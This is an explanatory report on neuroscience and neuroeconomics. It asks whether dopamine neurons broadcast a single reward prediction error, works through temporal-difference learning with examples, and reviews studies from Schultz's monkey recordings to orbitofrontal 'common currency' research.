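# Does the brain learn from one reward signal or many prediction errors?

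## Prediction errors, dopamine and three meanings of a single currency

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. In mammals, most dopamine neurons lie in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, and send long fibres (axons) forward into much of the brain. Dopamine is involved in movement, motivation and learning. The death of dopamine neurons causes the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, and nearly all the major drugs of abuse act on the dopamine system. Theorists are interested in dopamine's role in learning because many dopamine neurons fire in a pattern that resembles the reward prediction error (RPE), a quantity from computer science that measures the difference between the reward a learner receives and the reward it predicted.

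In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague described how dopamine activity in monkeys resembles a reward prediction error, and for years afterwards neuroscientists commonly thought that dopamine neurons broadcast this one number across the brain. Related work held that people and animals compare their options on a single scale. Later recordings found dopamine neurons that respond to threat, movement and novelty, and researchers now dispute how many prediction errors the brain uses and what those errors are about. The answer also matters to some theories of trained AI systems, which use the brain's reward learning as a model for how such systems learn values, meaning lasting dispositions to pursue or protect certain things.

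### Reward, value and prediction error

In an experiment, a reward is something an animal will work for, such as a drop of juice. In a formal model, it is a number, r, that the learner receives at each moment. Value is the amount of future reward the learner predicts from a situation or an action. This report uses the singular "value" only in this technical sense. A prediction error is the difference between what happened and what the learner predicted, and the learner uses it to correct the prediction.

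Psychologists arrived at prediction errors by studying conditioning. Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a bell that had accompanied food. Leon Kamin's experiments on rats in the late 1960s showed that such learning requires more than two events occurring close together in time, as Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) recount in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*. Once an animal has fully learned that one cue predicts an outcome, it learns little or nothing about a second cue presented alongside the first, even though the second cue also precedes the outcome every time. Psychologists call this effect blocking. Because the first cue already predicts the outcome, there is no error to learn from.

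Rescorla and Wagner put the idea into an equation in 1972. In their model, the animal adds up the predictions of all the cues present, subtracts the sum from the reward it receives, and adjusts each cue's prediction by a fraction of the difference. The model explains blocking, but it treats each trial as a single event, ignoring the timing within it, and it fails to explain second-order conditioning. Daw and Tobler (2014), in *Value Learning through Reinforcement*, give the example of a click that comes before a bell that already predicts food. The animal learns to salivate to the click even though food has never directly accompanied it.

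Temporal-difference (TD) learning deals with both problems. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it in the 1980s as a method for reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns from reward by trial and error. The version in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) keeps a value prediction, V, for every situation. Each time the learner passes from one situation to the next, it computes

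error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

and then corrects the prediction it had made:

V(now) changes by α × error.

Here r is the reward received between one situation and the next, V(now) is the value of the situation the learner leaves, and V(next) is the value of the one it enters. The discount factor γ (gamma) and the learning rate α (alpha) both lie between 0 and 1. γ makes later reward count for less, and α sets the size of the correction.

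Because of the V(next) term, an error can occur without any reward. Daw and Tobler illustrate this with American football, where most plays score no points but change the team's position on the field. A play that takes the ball unexpectedly close to the end zone leaves r at zero but raises the prediction of points to come, so the error is positive. The learner can then raise its earlier prediction, which was too low, without waiting for the final score. The click in second-order conditioning gains value from the bell in the same way.

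### A worked example

Suppose a tone sounds at unpredictable times and a reward of 4 follows a moment later. Let α be 0.5, and let γ be 1 so that delay does not reduce the reward's value. The animal starts with no prediction. Nothing happens after the reward, so V(next) is 0 at that point.

On the first trial, the error at the reward is 4 + 0 − 0 = 4. The tone's value rises by half the error, to 2. On the second trial, the same reward produces an error of 4 − 2 = 2, and the value rises to 3. On the third, the error is 1 and the value rises to 3.5. If the experimenter then withholds the reward, the error is 0 + 0 − 3.5 = −3.5, and the value falls by 1.75, to 1.75.

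The tone produces errors too. Most moments of waiting are followed by neither the tone nor a reward, so the value of the situation before the tone stays near zero. When the tone sounds, the value changes from about zero to whatever value the tone has by then.

| Trial | Error at the tone | Error at the time of reward | Value of the tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
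| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 4 (no reward) | 3.5 | −3.5 | 1.75 |

With training, the error moves from the reward to the cue that predicts it, and a missing reward produces a negative error at the moment the reward was due. Experimenters look for the same pattern in dopamine neurons: a burst of firing to an unexpected reward, a burst to a cue that predicts reward, and a pause when an expected reward fails to come. These bursts and pauses, which last well under a second, are called phasic dopamine. Dopamine also has a background level that varies slowly and may serve other purposes.

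The prediction in this example is a running average of past rewards. With α at 0.5, the latest reward has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth, so three rewards of 4 give a prediction of 3.5. A smaller α would average over more past rewards. If the reward came at random on half the trials, some errors would be positive and others negative, and the prediction would hover around 2, the same as for a guaranteed reward of 2. Distributional reinforcement learning, a later extension, tracks the whole range of possible rewards instead of only their average.

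### The midbrain and the striatum

Most midbrain dopamine neurons belong to two adjoining clusters, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra, with no clear boundary between them. A mouse has only about 30,000 of these neurons, according to *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum form an anatomically distinct subclass* (Menegas, Bergan and colleagues, 2015). A macaque has about 100,000, according to Daw and Tobler, but each neuron has about 500,000 sites where it can release dopamine.

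Their main target is the striatum, the input structure of a group of deep brain nuclei that help select actions. Three parts of it matter for the dispute about reward signals. The ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, is closely tied to predicting reward. Researchers associate the dorsal striatum mainly with choosing actions. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, responds to threat, novelty and movement.

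Menegas and colleagues used a modified rabies virus in mice to label the neurons that feed directly into dopamine neurons, separately for the dopamine neurons that serve each of eight target areas. Most of these populations received similar inputs. The exception was the neurons serving the tail of the striatum, which received relatively few inputs from the ventral striatum and more from three other regions. The study also drew on earlier evidence that a single dopamine neuron tends to supply just one area. Such wiring would allow different areas to receive different signals, but it doesn't show that they do, and the similar inputs to most populations are a reason to expect a good deal of overlap. Because the cell bodies of neurons with different targets are intermingled in the midbrain, experimenters also can't tell where a neuron sends its signal from its location alone.

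Learning probably takes place where dopamine meets input from the cortex. Axons from the cortex carry information about the animal's surroundings, internal state and movements to the striatum's output neurons. Dopamine axons end close to these connections, and well-timed dopamine changes their strength. In the standard account, these strengths store the predictions, and dopamine is the teaching signal that corrects them.

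The output neurons come in two main classes, named after the dopamine receptors they carry. On balance, D1 neurons promote actions and D2 neurons suppress them. *The direct and indirect pathways of the basal ganglia* explains that this difference comes from the number of inhibitory links downstream. D1 neurons inhibit cells that inhibit movement centres, and so release those centres. The route from D2 neurons contains one more inhibitory link, which reverses the effect.

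Dopamine also has opposite effects on learning in the two classes. Connections onto D1 neurons strengthen when activity coincides with a rise in dopamine, and connections onto D2 neurons strengthen when it coincides with a fall. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* points out the problem that a fall in dopamine after a bad outcome can reinforce the D2 activity that led to it. To solve this, the paper proposes that once the animal has selected an action, the D1 neurons that promote it and the D2 neurons that suppress it both become active. A bad outcome then strengthens connections onto the D2 neurons that will suppress the action next time. Recordings from the striatum support this proposal. Even so, "go" and "stop" are only rough labels for the two classes. In mice, stimulating D1 neurons is rewarding and stimulating D2 neurons is aversive, but *Surprises From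 the Basal Ganglia* describes later work in which learning altered or even reversed these roles.

### How researchers measure and alter dopamine

Single-neuron recording, in which a fine electrode next to a cell detects each electrical impulse, or spike, is the most direct way to find out whether two dopamine neurons respond differently. Negative errors are harder to read from spikes than positive ones because dopamine neurons at rest fire only about 0.1 to 7 times a second, which leaves little room for the rate to fall. Researchers therefore also look at how long a pause in firing lasts.

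Fibre photometry uses a thin optical fibre in the brain to collect light from a fluorescent protein that researchers make neurons produce. The protein brightens either with calcium, a sign of neural activity, or with dopamine itself. The method shows the dopamine signal reaching a chosen part of the striatum, but it adds up the light from many axons, so the signal can look uniform even if the neurons supplying that region respond differently from one another.

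Neither method can show whether a signal causes learning. To test this, researchers use optogenetics. They put light-sensitive proteins into chosen neurons, then use light to switch those neurons on or off. If an animal returns to the place where its dopamine neurons were switched on, it has learned from the dopamine. However, the artificial bursts may not resemble natural ones. Sutton and Barto accept the early optogenetic experiments as convincing evidence that phasic dopamine drives learning, but add that none of them showed that the signal is specifically a TD error.

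Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, gave mice an odour followed on most trials by optogenetic stimulation of dopamine axons in the nucleus accumbens, in place of a natural reward. They matched the strength of the stimulation to the effect of a drop of water. Over training, dopamine began to rise at the odour and to dip when the stimulation failed to come. Both effects were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. D1 neurons also came to respond more strongly to the odour, but D2 neurons did not. The researchers then stimulated D1 neurons directly in untrained mice. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began and fell when it ended, much as V(next) − V(now) would for a prediction that steps up and later steps down. This is strong evidence that the circuit through the nucleus accumbens can compute a TD error, but it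 does not establish what dopamine does in other parts of the striatum.

Ablation destroys neurons or their axons, often with a toxin that dopamine neurons take up. If an animal no longer learns something after losing the dopamine supply to one region, that supply was probably necessary. *Integrating the Roles of Midbrain Dopamine Circuits in Behavior and Neuropsychiatric Disease* describes this use of ablation in the tail of the striatum. The damage is permanent and removes the background level of dopamine along with the bursts and pauses, so it is hard to tell which of them the animal needed.

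Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. The blood-oxygen signal in the striatum rises and falls much as a reward prediction error would. Daw and Tobler warn that this signal is a nonspecific metabolic response and does not directly measure dopamine release.

### Three claims about a single currency

The claim that the brain uses a single currency of reward can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often switch between them.

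"A single currency" can be a claim about choice, called the common-currency claim. According to this claim, someone choosing between an apple and an hour's rest, or a monkey choosing between juice and water, compares the options on one scale of value and takes the higher-valued one. The claim doesn't specify how the brain learned those values.

The broadcast claim is that one teaching signal goes out to all the circuits that learn, and that this signal is scalar, a single number at each moment. Daw and Tobler argue that most target regions should receive a similar message, because dopamine axons branch very widely, electrical coupling between dopamine neurons helps keep them in step, and the neurons tend to respond alike in recordings. They allow that the same message may have different effects in different places. Sutton and Barto point out that, if the claim is right, all the dopamine neurons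 of the VTA and substantia nigra should be active more or less identically. They already saw evidence for a more complicated picture. They also saw that separate errors could be useful when a decision is made up of smaller decisions, because each part of the system could then get credit or blame for its own contribution.

The last claim, the one-reward claim, is that all prediction errors measure the same underlying reward, however many errors there are. An error about danger, or about which of two equally good foods arrived, would count against this claim unless researchers could show that the error was really about reward.

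The one-reward claim can be true while the broadcast claim is false. For example, a rat might receive 4 drops of juice, its only reward, whenever a tone and a light come on together. One of its learning circuits has input only about the tone and predicts 3 drops. Another has input only about the light and predicts 1. If each circuit learns from its own error, the juice produces an error of 1 in the tone circuit and 3 in the light circuit. Both errors are about juice, but no single number could represent both. A broadcast system of the Rescorla–Wagner type would instead add the predictions, subtract the total of 4 from the 4 drops received, and send an error of zero to both circuits. Learning would stop there, whereas with separate errors it would continue until each circuit predicted all 4 drops by itself.

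If every circuit receives the same reward prediction error, that error is computed from a single reward. Evidence that the error is broadcast therefore also supports the one-reward claim, but evidence against a broadcast does not refute it. For example, *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions* reports that dopamine signals in three parts of the striatum all resembled temporal difference errors, but were biased towards positive or negative errors depending on the region. This counts against a uniform broadcast, but it does not show that there is a second kind of reward. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* applies similar reasoning to dopamine's responses to movement, arousal and salient events, and concludes that they do not undermine the prediction error's role in maximising reward. Experiments will have to test whether this reasoning covers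 every response of dopamine neurons.

The common-currency claim can hold even if both of the others fail. Suppose a rat has one system that learns about food from errors in predicted food, and another that learns about water from errors in predicted water. The left lever predicts 3 units of food and the right lever predicts 2 units of water. When the rat chooses, its brain multiplies each prediction by the current need, 0.5 for food and 1 for water. The left lever scores 1.5 and the right lever scores 2, so the rat presses the right one. It compares the levers on one scale even though it learned about them from two separate errors. If the rat grows hungrier and the weight on food rises to 1, the left lever scores 3 and the rat presses that one instead, without any new learning. Conversely, a broadcast signal does not guarantee a common scale. One dopamine signal could train separate habits,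 each triggered by its own cue, in an animal that never compares two options.

The three claims require different evidence. Studies of how people and animals trade one good for another can test the common-currency claim without recording dopamine. Testing the broadcast claim requires comparing dopamine signals between neurons or between target regions. Testing the one-reward claim requires changing something other than the amount of reward, or changing one kind of reward while leaving another alone, and then checking which errors respond. Because a result can refute one claim without refuting the other two, the later sections state which claim each result bears on.

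## Dopamine as one broadcast reward error, 1990s to 2016

### From blocking to dopamine

The single-signal view grew out of Kamin's discovery of blocking, in which animals learn little about a second cue when it is paired with one that already predicts the reward. Later experimenters restored learning about the second cue by changing either the size of the reward or its sensory properties, according to Dudhabhate and Costa. The effect of sensory properties is hard to explain if the error concerns only the amount of reward, unless the animals also liked one version better.

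The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which corrects every cue on a trial with the same error, can explain why a larger reward has this effect. Suppose a tone already predicts 4 drops of juice and the experimenter adds a light. As long as the animal receives 4 drops, the error is 0 and the light's prediction stays at 0. If the experimenter gives 6 drops, the error is 2. With a learning rate of 0.25, the tone and the light each gain 0.5, so the animal starts to learn about the light. The rule also allows more noticeable cues to have higher learning rates, which explains why a loud tone gains more than a dim light when the two appear together.

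If each cue had its own error, the animal would have learned about the light from the start. Blocking is therefore behavioural evidence that cues share an error, at least when they predict the same reward in the same situation.

In *A framework for mesencephalic dopamine systems based on predictive Hebbian learning*, Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) proposed that dopamine carries this error. In their model, activity in the cortex predicts future reward, and dopamine neurons send the errors in those predictions to their many targets. Firing above the baseline rate represents a positive error, and firing below it a negative one. Montague recalls in an account published by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that the paper was rejected seven times before it was published.

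A year later, *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that the theory fit recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. As TD learning predicts, the neurons fired in a burst after an unexpected reward, paused when an expected reward was omitted, and did not respond to a reward that a cue had fully predicted. The last result was especially persuasive because a neuron that simply registered reward would have responded as strongly to a predicted reward as to an unexpected one.

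However, only 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons in those experiments behaved this way. Dudhabhate and Costa see this as an early sign of the diversity found in later recordings. The 1997 abstract also made a slightly broader claim than the version that became standard, describing errors about "future salient and rewarding events".

### Measuring the size of the error

These responses show whether an error is positive, negative or zero, but the theory also predicts its size. Bayer and Glimcher (2005) tested this in two monkeys in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*. Each monkey looked at a central light and chose when to shift its gaze to a second one. It earned a reward only if it shifted during one unmarked interval of the four-second trial, and shifting later in that interval earned it more liquid, from 0.2 up to 0.28 millilitres. About every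 100 trials, the experimenters moved the interval without warning, so the monkeys' rewards kept changing.

Bayer and Glimcher then looked for the combination of the current reward and the ten before it that best predicted the firing of 50 neurons just after the reward. The current reward had a large positive weight, and earlier rewards had negative weights that shrank the further back they lay. The neurons' firing therefore reflected the current reward minus a running average of past ones. Past rewards would have made no difference if the neurons had merely registered reward. The best-fitting learning rate was 0.7, so the most recent past reward made up 70% of the prediction, the one before it 21%, and the one before that about 6%. Reward history had a significant effect on 44 of the 50 neurons.

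The fit was much worse for negative errors. When a reward fell well short of the average, the neurons stopped firing, so a very large shortfall produced the same response as a smaller one. The neurons fired only about five times a second at rest, so the 150-millisecond window in which Bayer and Glimcher counted spikes would hold less than one on average even without an error. They suggested that another system, perhaps one using serotonin, might carry negative errors. If so, the brain would need at least two teaching signals. But they cautioned that nearly all the negative errors came from trials with no reward, and that the neurons might signal the size of a shortfall through the intervals between spikes.

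Two other features of the study limit what it can show about the whole dopamine system. Bayer and Glimcher classified a neuron as dopaminergic partly because it responded to unexpected reward, so their sample would have missed any dopamine neurons that did not. Also, although the neurons carried something very like the theory's error, it bore no systematic relation to how the monkeys changed their timing on the next trial, so the monkeys did not seem to use it to decide when to move.

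*Updating dopamine reward signals* describes another test, this time of errors that occur before any reward arrives. Monkeys worked through several steps, with reward becoming more likely towards the end. The discounted sum of future rewards was highest in the middle of the sequence, so TD learning predicts the largest errors there. Dopamine responses closely followed the predicted pattern. The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot make this prediction because it does not represent timing within a trial.

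### Undoing blocking with light

None of these recordings could show that dopamine causes learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) returned to blocking to test this in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*. Earlier recordings had shown that dopamine neurons barely respond to the reward in a blocking experiment, because the animal already expects it. If the animal fails to learn about the new cue because the dopamine burst is missing, an artificial burst should restore the learning.

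The rats first learned, over 14 or 15 sessions, that they could get sugar water from a port while a 30-second sound was playing. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound, but the reward stayed the same. In the experimental group, a laser activated dopamine neurons in the VTA for one second each time the sugar water arrived. One control group received the same stimulation between trials. Another received the laser with the sugar water, but its rats lacked the genetic modification that made dopamine neurons sensitive to light. A day later, the researchers presented the flashing light alone, without sugar water or laser, and measured how long the rats spent at the port.

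On the first presentation, the experimental rats spent more time there than either control group. They had learned about the light, which blocking would normally have prevented. Over all three presentations, however, the difference between the groups was only a trend (p = 0.055). In a separate demonstration of ordinary blocking, the same team found a clear effect over three presentations but no reliable effect on the first. The central result of the study, which Dudhabhate and Costa call an "instant classic", rests largely on one presentation of the light.

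The results on extinction, the fading of a learned response when its reward stops, were stronger. The researchers replaced the sugar water with plain water in one experiment and with nothing in another. Control rats soon responded less to the sound. Rats that received stimulation when the sugar water was due responded more than the controls, though less than before. The next day, with the laser off, the stimulated rats from the no-reward experiment still went to the port faster and stayed longer than controls. Those from the plain-water experiment still went faster but did not stay longer.

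Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the laser had simply made the sugar water more attractive. They paired stimulation with one of two flavours that rats liked equally, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavour.

It is harder to rule out that the laser acted as a second reward, which the rats learned to expect from the flashing light. Steinberg and colleagues replied that this would require a separate error for each cue, and that such errors cannot explain blocking. This is a good argument against separate errors for each cue, but it leaves open separate errors for each kind of reward. A rat could compute one error for sugar water from the combined predictions of both cues, which would produce ordinary blocking, and a second error for the unexpected stimulation. Steinberg and colleagues also argued that a rat would have trouble telling the stimulation from the sugar water, since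 dopamine neurons did not appear to distinguish rewards by their sensory properties.

The rats might have learned either that the flashing light was good in itself or that it led to sugar water. Simple TD learning, which researchers call model-free, covers only the first possibility, because it gives the cue a value but stores nothing about which event will follow. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three later experiments in which rats received dopamine stimulation while learning. The rats associated the cues with the events that followed, whether or not those events were rewarding, but the cues did not gain value. If this holds generally, dopamine bursts drive learning, but unblocking does not prove that they carry an error in value.

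### Subtraction and scaled copies

Eshel, Bukwich and colleagues (2015), in *Arithmetic and local circuitry underlying dopamine prediction errors*, studied how the brain computes the error. They gave thirsty mice drops of water ranging from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. On about half the trials, an odour signalled when the water would come but not how much. On most other trials, the water came without warning. The researchers had made dopamine neurons sensitive to light, so they could identify 40 of the neurons they recorded in the VTA as dopamine neurons by their response to a laser.

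The neurons responded less to water when the odour had signalled it. Expectation could reduce the response by division or by subtraction. Dividing by two would remove 2 spikes from a response of 4 and 10 from a response of 20, while subtracting 2 would remove the same number from both. The reduction was roughly constant across drop sizes, which pointed to subtraction, and 35 of the 40 neurons showed this pattern individually. The Rescorla–Wagner and TD rules require subtraction, because dividing one positive number by another can never produce a negative error.

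The researchers traced part of the subtraction to neighbouring neurons that release GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. These neurons fire steadily while a mouse waits for an expected reward. Stimulating them reduced dopamine responses to unexpected water, again by subtraction. Silencing them partly restored the responses to expected water, as though the mouse had expected less. The effect may have been partial because other inputs also carry the prediction, or because the virus used to silence the GABA neurons reached only about half of them. The researchers also stimulated GABA neurons whenever they presented one of two odours that predicted the same amount of water. The mice came to lick less for that odour, even on trials without stimulation.

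To test whether every dopamine neuron computes the same error, Eshel, Tian and colleagues (2016) compared the 40 neurons one by one in *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error*. The largest drop of water raised firing by 2 spikes a second in some neurons and by almost 30 in others. But a single curve relating drop size to firing, multiplied by one scaling factor for each neuron, explained on average 84% of the variation in a neuron's responses to reward.

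The same factor predicted how much a neuron's response fell when the mouse expected the water. The average reduction was 3.2 spikes a second, but it was larger in more responsive neurons. For a drop of 2.5 microlitres, one neuron's response fell from 3.3 to 1.5 spikes a second, another's from 5.5 to 2, and a third's from 7.5 to 3. In a second experiment, with 31 neurons from other mice, different odours predicted water with a probability of 10, 50 or 90%. Compared with a completely unexpected drop, the response fell by about 8, 54 and 80% respectively, and at each probability the percentage reduction was similar across neurons.

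Pairs of neurons also tended to vary together from trial to trial, even when the mouse received the same cue and reward. Eshel and colleagues inferred that the neurons share inputs, and that a target cell would gain little by combining signals from many of them. The neurons that responded most strongly to water also tended to show the deepest dips when expected water did not come or when the mouse received a puff of air to the face, so this sample showed no sign of a separate group of neurons specialised for bad events. Eshel and colleagues concluded that most dopamine neurons in the lateral VTA carry the same information, though a later analysis of these recordings found diversity among the neurons.

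### Why one number seemed enough

A TD learner can train a very large set of connections with one number, the prediction error. Each connection changes in proportion to the error multiplied by a record of its own recent activity. An unexpected reward strengthens the connections that were active before it and leaves silent ones unchanged. Because each connection could keep its own record, the brain would need to send only the error over long distances.

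Dopamine neurons seemed well suited to sending such a number because their axons branch widely. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, wrote that they "emit a global reward signal to striatum and frontal cortex". Eshel and colleagues added that no dopamine neuron can reach every target, and that a connection in a target area may receive dopamine from only one or a few neurons. They argued that if all the neurons carry the same error, it does not matter which ones supply a given connection.

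The theory had other attractions. TD learning had trained a computer to play backgammon at master level, and theorists could now describe addiction as an error signal that never fades, because a drug keeps raising dopamine however well the user predicts its effects. Dudhabhate and Costa note that such explanations remain in dispute, but a precise theory of dopamine made it possible to state and test them. Other laboratories also found the same basic response patterns in different tasks and species, using different recording methods.

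### What simple tasks with one reward could not show

The evidence that dopamine neurons are uniform came mostly from tasks in which a uniform signal and a set of separate signals would look the same. In the Eshel experiments, mice predicted reward from one odour at a time. Even if several learning circuits had each computed their own error, they would all have used the same information about the reward, so their errors would have been nearly identical. Telling the two possibilities apart requires a task in which different circuits should make different predictions. Dudhabhate and Costa make a similar point about the theory as a whole. They argue that dopamine mostly follows simple TD learning in tasks that simple TD learning can solve, and that the discrepancies appear when animals do something more complicated.

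Eshel and colleagues also recorded only in the lateral VTA, and acknowledged that neurons in the medial VTA or the substantia nigra might respond differently. They singled out the neurons that project to the tail of the striatum, which have unusual inputs. Steinberg's experiment shows that a rat can learn from a common signal, but it doesn't show that the brain produces one, because the laser imposed the signal by driving many VTA neurons at once.

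The claim that dopamine broadcasts a single reward error went almost untested because the experiments relied on one kind of reward. Eshel's mice worked only for water, and Steinberg's rats mainly for sugar water. When only the amount of water changes, an error about water has the same value as an error about reward in general, so the experiment can't distinguish them.

A few experiments did use more than one reward. Schultz (2019), in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, describes a monkey that preferred blackcurrant juice to orange juice. A cue told the monkey that it would receive one or the other, with equal probability. The dopamine response was positive when the blackcurrant juice came and negative when the orange juice came, as if the neurons compared each juice with the average value of the two. This is evidence that dopamine neurons can place two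 different drinks on one scale. But a neuron that responded only to errors about drinks would have behaved the same way as one that responded to errors about every kind of reward. To tell them apart, experimenters would have to vary drinks and a very different reward, such as food, independently.

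## Do all goods share one scale of value? Neuroeconomics from 2002 onward

A thirsty animal may have to choose between drinking and avoiding a predator, and a tired one between resting and finding food. Since about 2002, many researchers in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make economic choices, have accepted the common-currency claim that a brain compares all its options on one scale. Most of the evidence for this claim comes from the frontal lobes rather than from dopamine neurons.

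### Why a brain might need one scale

An apple and an hour's rest have no common unit, so according to one argument, a brain must convert both into a single quantity to choose between them. Economists call this quantity utility or subjective value, meaning what an option is worth to a particular chooser. Read Montague, who had helped develop the prediction-error theory of dopamine, and Gregory Berns made a version of this argument in 2002. Paul Glimcher and his colleagues later looked for the quantity in the human brain.

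The idea of subjective value is much older, as Hayden and Niv (2021) recount in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. Daniel Bernoulli used it in 1738 to explain why people pay so little to play a coin-tossing game. The player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third and so on. Each possible outcome adds 50 cents to the average prize (half of $1, a quarter of $2, an eighth of $4), and there are infinitely many outcomes, so the average is infinite. Yet people refuse to pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli argued that each extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many.

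If choice depends on a common scale of value, activity somewhere in the brain should track a good's value on that scale, whatever the good is. *Representations of Value in the Brain* derives this prediction from economic theory and describes the excitement when neuroscientists began to find such activity.

Another argument for a common scale is efficiency. Sripada (2026) calls this the "How else?" argument in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*. Without a common scale, a brain would have to store an exchange rate for every pair of goods, so ten goods would require 45 exchange rates instead of 10 positions on a scale. If one food turned out to be less nourishing than expected, the brain would have to revise nine exchange rates instead of one position.

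A common scale would therefore be useful, but that doesn't show that brains have one. Hayden and Niv cite the economist Milton Friedman, who compared people making economic choices to a skilled billiards player. The player makes shots as if working out the geometry, but may know none. Similarly, anyone whose choices are consistent enough will choose as if maximising some quantity, however their brain makes them. Economists usually stop at this "as if" claim, whereas neuroeconomists generally claim that the quantity exists in the brain. They also take it to be cardinal, meaning it represents how much better one option is than another. An ordinal scale, which only ranks the options, would be enough for choosing between an apple and an orange.

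### One monkey's exchange rate between juices

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported what seemed to be a cardinal quantity of this kind. They recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two drinks. On each trial, the monkey looked at a central point on a screen while two offers appeared. One or two seconds later, it chose one by looking at it. The experimenters varied the amount of each drink and which side it appeared on.

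*Choices, Values and Neurons* (Padoa Schioppa, 2010) describes one monkey's choices between water and a low-sugar Kool-Aid. The monkey preferred one unit of water to a small amount of Kool-Aid, but switched when offered enough Kool-Aid. A curve fitted to its choices put the switching point at 4.1 units, so one unit of water was worth 4.1 units of Kool-Aid to the monkey in that session. The exchange rate differs between monkeys, drinks and sessions.

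In another session, one unit of juice A was worth 3.2 units of juice B. If subjective value rises in proportion to the amount of juice, this rate gives the worth of every choice in units of B:

| Offer | Expected choice | Worth of the choice, in units of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of A or 2 of B | 1 of A | 3.2 |
| 1 of A or 6 of B | 6 of B | 6 |
| 2 of A or 1 of B | 2 of A | 6.4 |
| 3 of A or 1 of B | 3 of A | 9.6 |
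| 1 of A or 10 of B | 10 of B | 10 |

A neuron that tracks the value of the monkey's choice should fire about as much for 2 units of A as for 6 of B, and about as much for 3 of A as for 10 of B. One neuron from this session did, and the value of the choice explained 90% of the variation in its firing. Padoa Schioppa calculated an exchange rate from the neuron by dividing the extra firing for each unit of A by the extra firing for each unit of B. The result was 3.0, close to the 3.2 from the monkey's behaviour, but the margin of 1.4 in either direction makes one neuron a poor measure of the rate. Padoa Schioppa made the same comparison for 817 responses of this type and concluded that OFC neurons represent subjective value linearly.

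Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three groups of neurons in the original recordings. Offer value cells tracked the value of one of the juices on offer. Chosen value cells tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and taste cells tracked which juice it chose. The responses did not depend on where the juice appeared or which way the monkey moved its eyes.

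If the neurons use a stable scale, their response to apple juice should not depend on whether the alternative is grape juice or water. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad tested this by offering three juices in pairs and recording from 557 neurons. They found that neurons responded to a juice's value in the same way whatever the alternative was. This could explain why choices are normally transitive. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a diner who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon, and so should also prefer lobster to salmon. On a cardinal scale, the exchange rates must be consistent too. If one unit of A is worth 2 of B, and one of B is worth 1.5 of C, one of A must be worth 3 of C.

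Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also review experiments that varied more than the type and amount of juice. The activity of OFC neurons reflected how long the monkey had to wait, how likely the juice was to arrive and how much effort it required. In one experiment, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and OFC activity reflected the trade-off that their choices revealed. This is better evidence for a common scale than a choice between two juices, because looking at a picture doesn't relieve thirst.

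Damage to the OFC affects choices as well. Monkeys that have eaten their fill of one food normally switch to another, but do so much less after losing the OFC. People with OFC damage make intransitive choices between foods more often than other people. But monkeys with damage to the central OFC keep their basic food preferences, so an animal can prefer one food to another without any scale of value this area may provide.

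The results from rodents were less consistent. In rats, the amount of food and the delay before it arrived affected different groups of OFC neurons, which suggested that the rat OFC does not combine the two. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, then gave mice a version of the juice task and found the same three groups of neurons as in monkeys. Switching off the lateral orbital area made the exchange rates between juices change erratically. But the mouse neurons represented options by location, not by juice type. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions*, argues more generally that theories that assign utility to goods but not to actions cannot explain real-world decisions.

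### From overlapping brain activity to a shared code

Human imaging extends the evidence to a much wider range of goods. In a typical experiment, people state how much they would pay for snacks, sums of money and consumer goods. The researchers look for brain areas where the fMRI signal rises with the amount people would pay in every category. They often find them in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), which lies low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes and partly overlaps the OFC.

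*The valuation system* (2013), a meta-analysis of 206 fMRI studies, found that the signal in some regions rose with subjective value in some studies and fell as value rose in others, as it might if those regions responded to anything important, good or bad. The signal in the vmPFC and part of the ventral striatum mostly rose with value. Sripada lists attractive faces, social gains and moral outcomes among the other things that activate these two areas.

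This overlap does not prove that the brain uses one scale. Even the smallest unit of an fMRI image covers a great many neurons. Some might respond only to food and others only to money, and the combined signal would still rise with the value of both. Even if the same neurons responded to both, they might not use the same scale for each. Suppose they fired 10 times a second for a snack worth €1 to someone and also for €5 in cash. A circuit that compared only firing rates would treat the two as equal.

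In a 2012 review quoted in the blog commentary *The root of all value* (2014), Dino Levy and Glimcher proposed a stricter test, in which two rewards that a person finds equally desirable should produce equal brain activity. The year before, they had asked people in a scanner to choose between different kinds of rewards, to compare brain activity with the trade-offs people made. Sripada cites several studies in which activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum predicted people's exchange rates or choices between goods. These findings are better evidence for a common scale than overlap is, but they still cannot show what individual neurons are doing.

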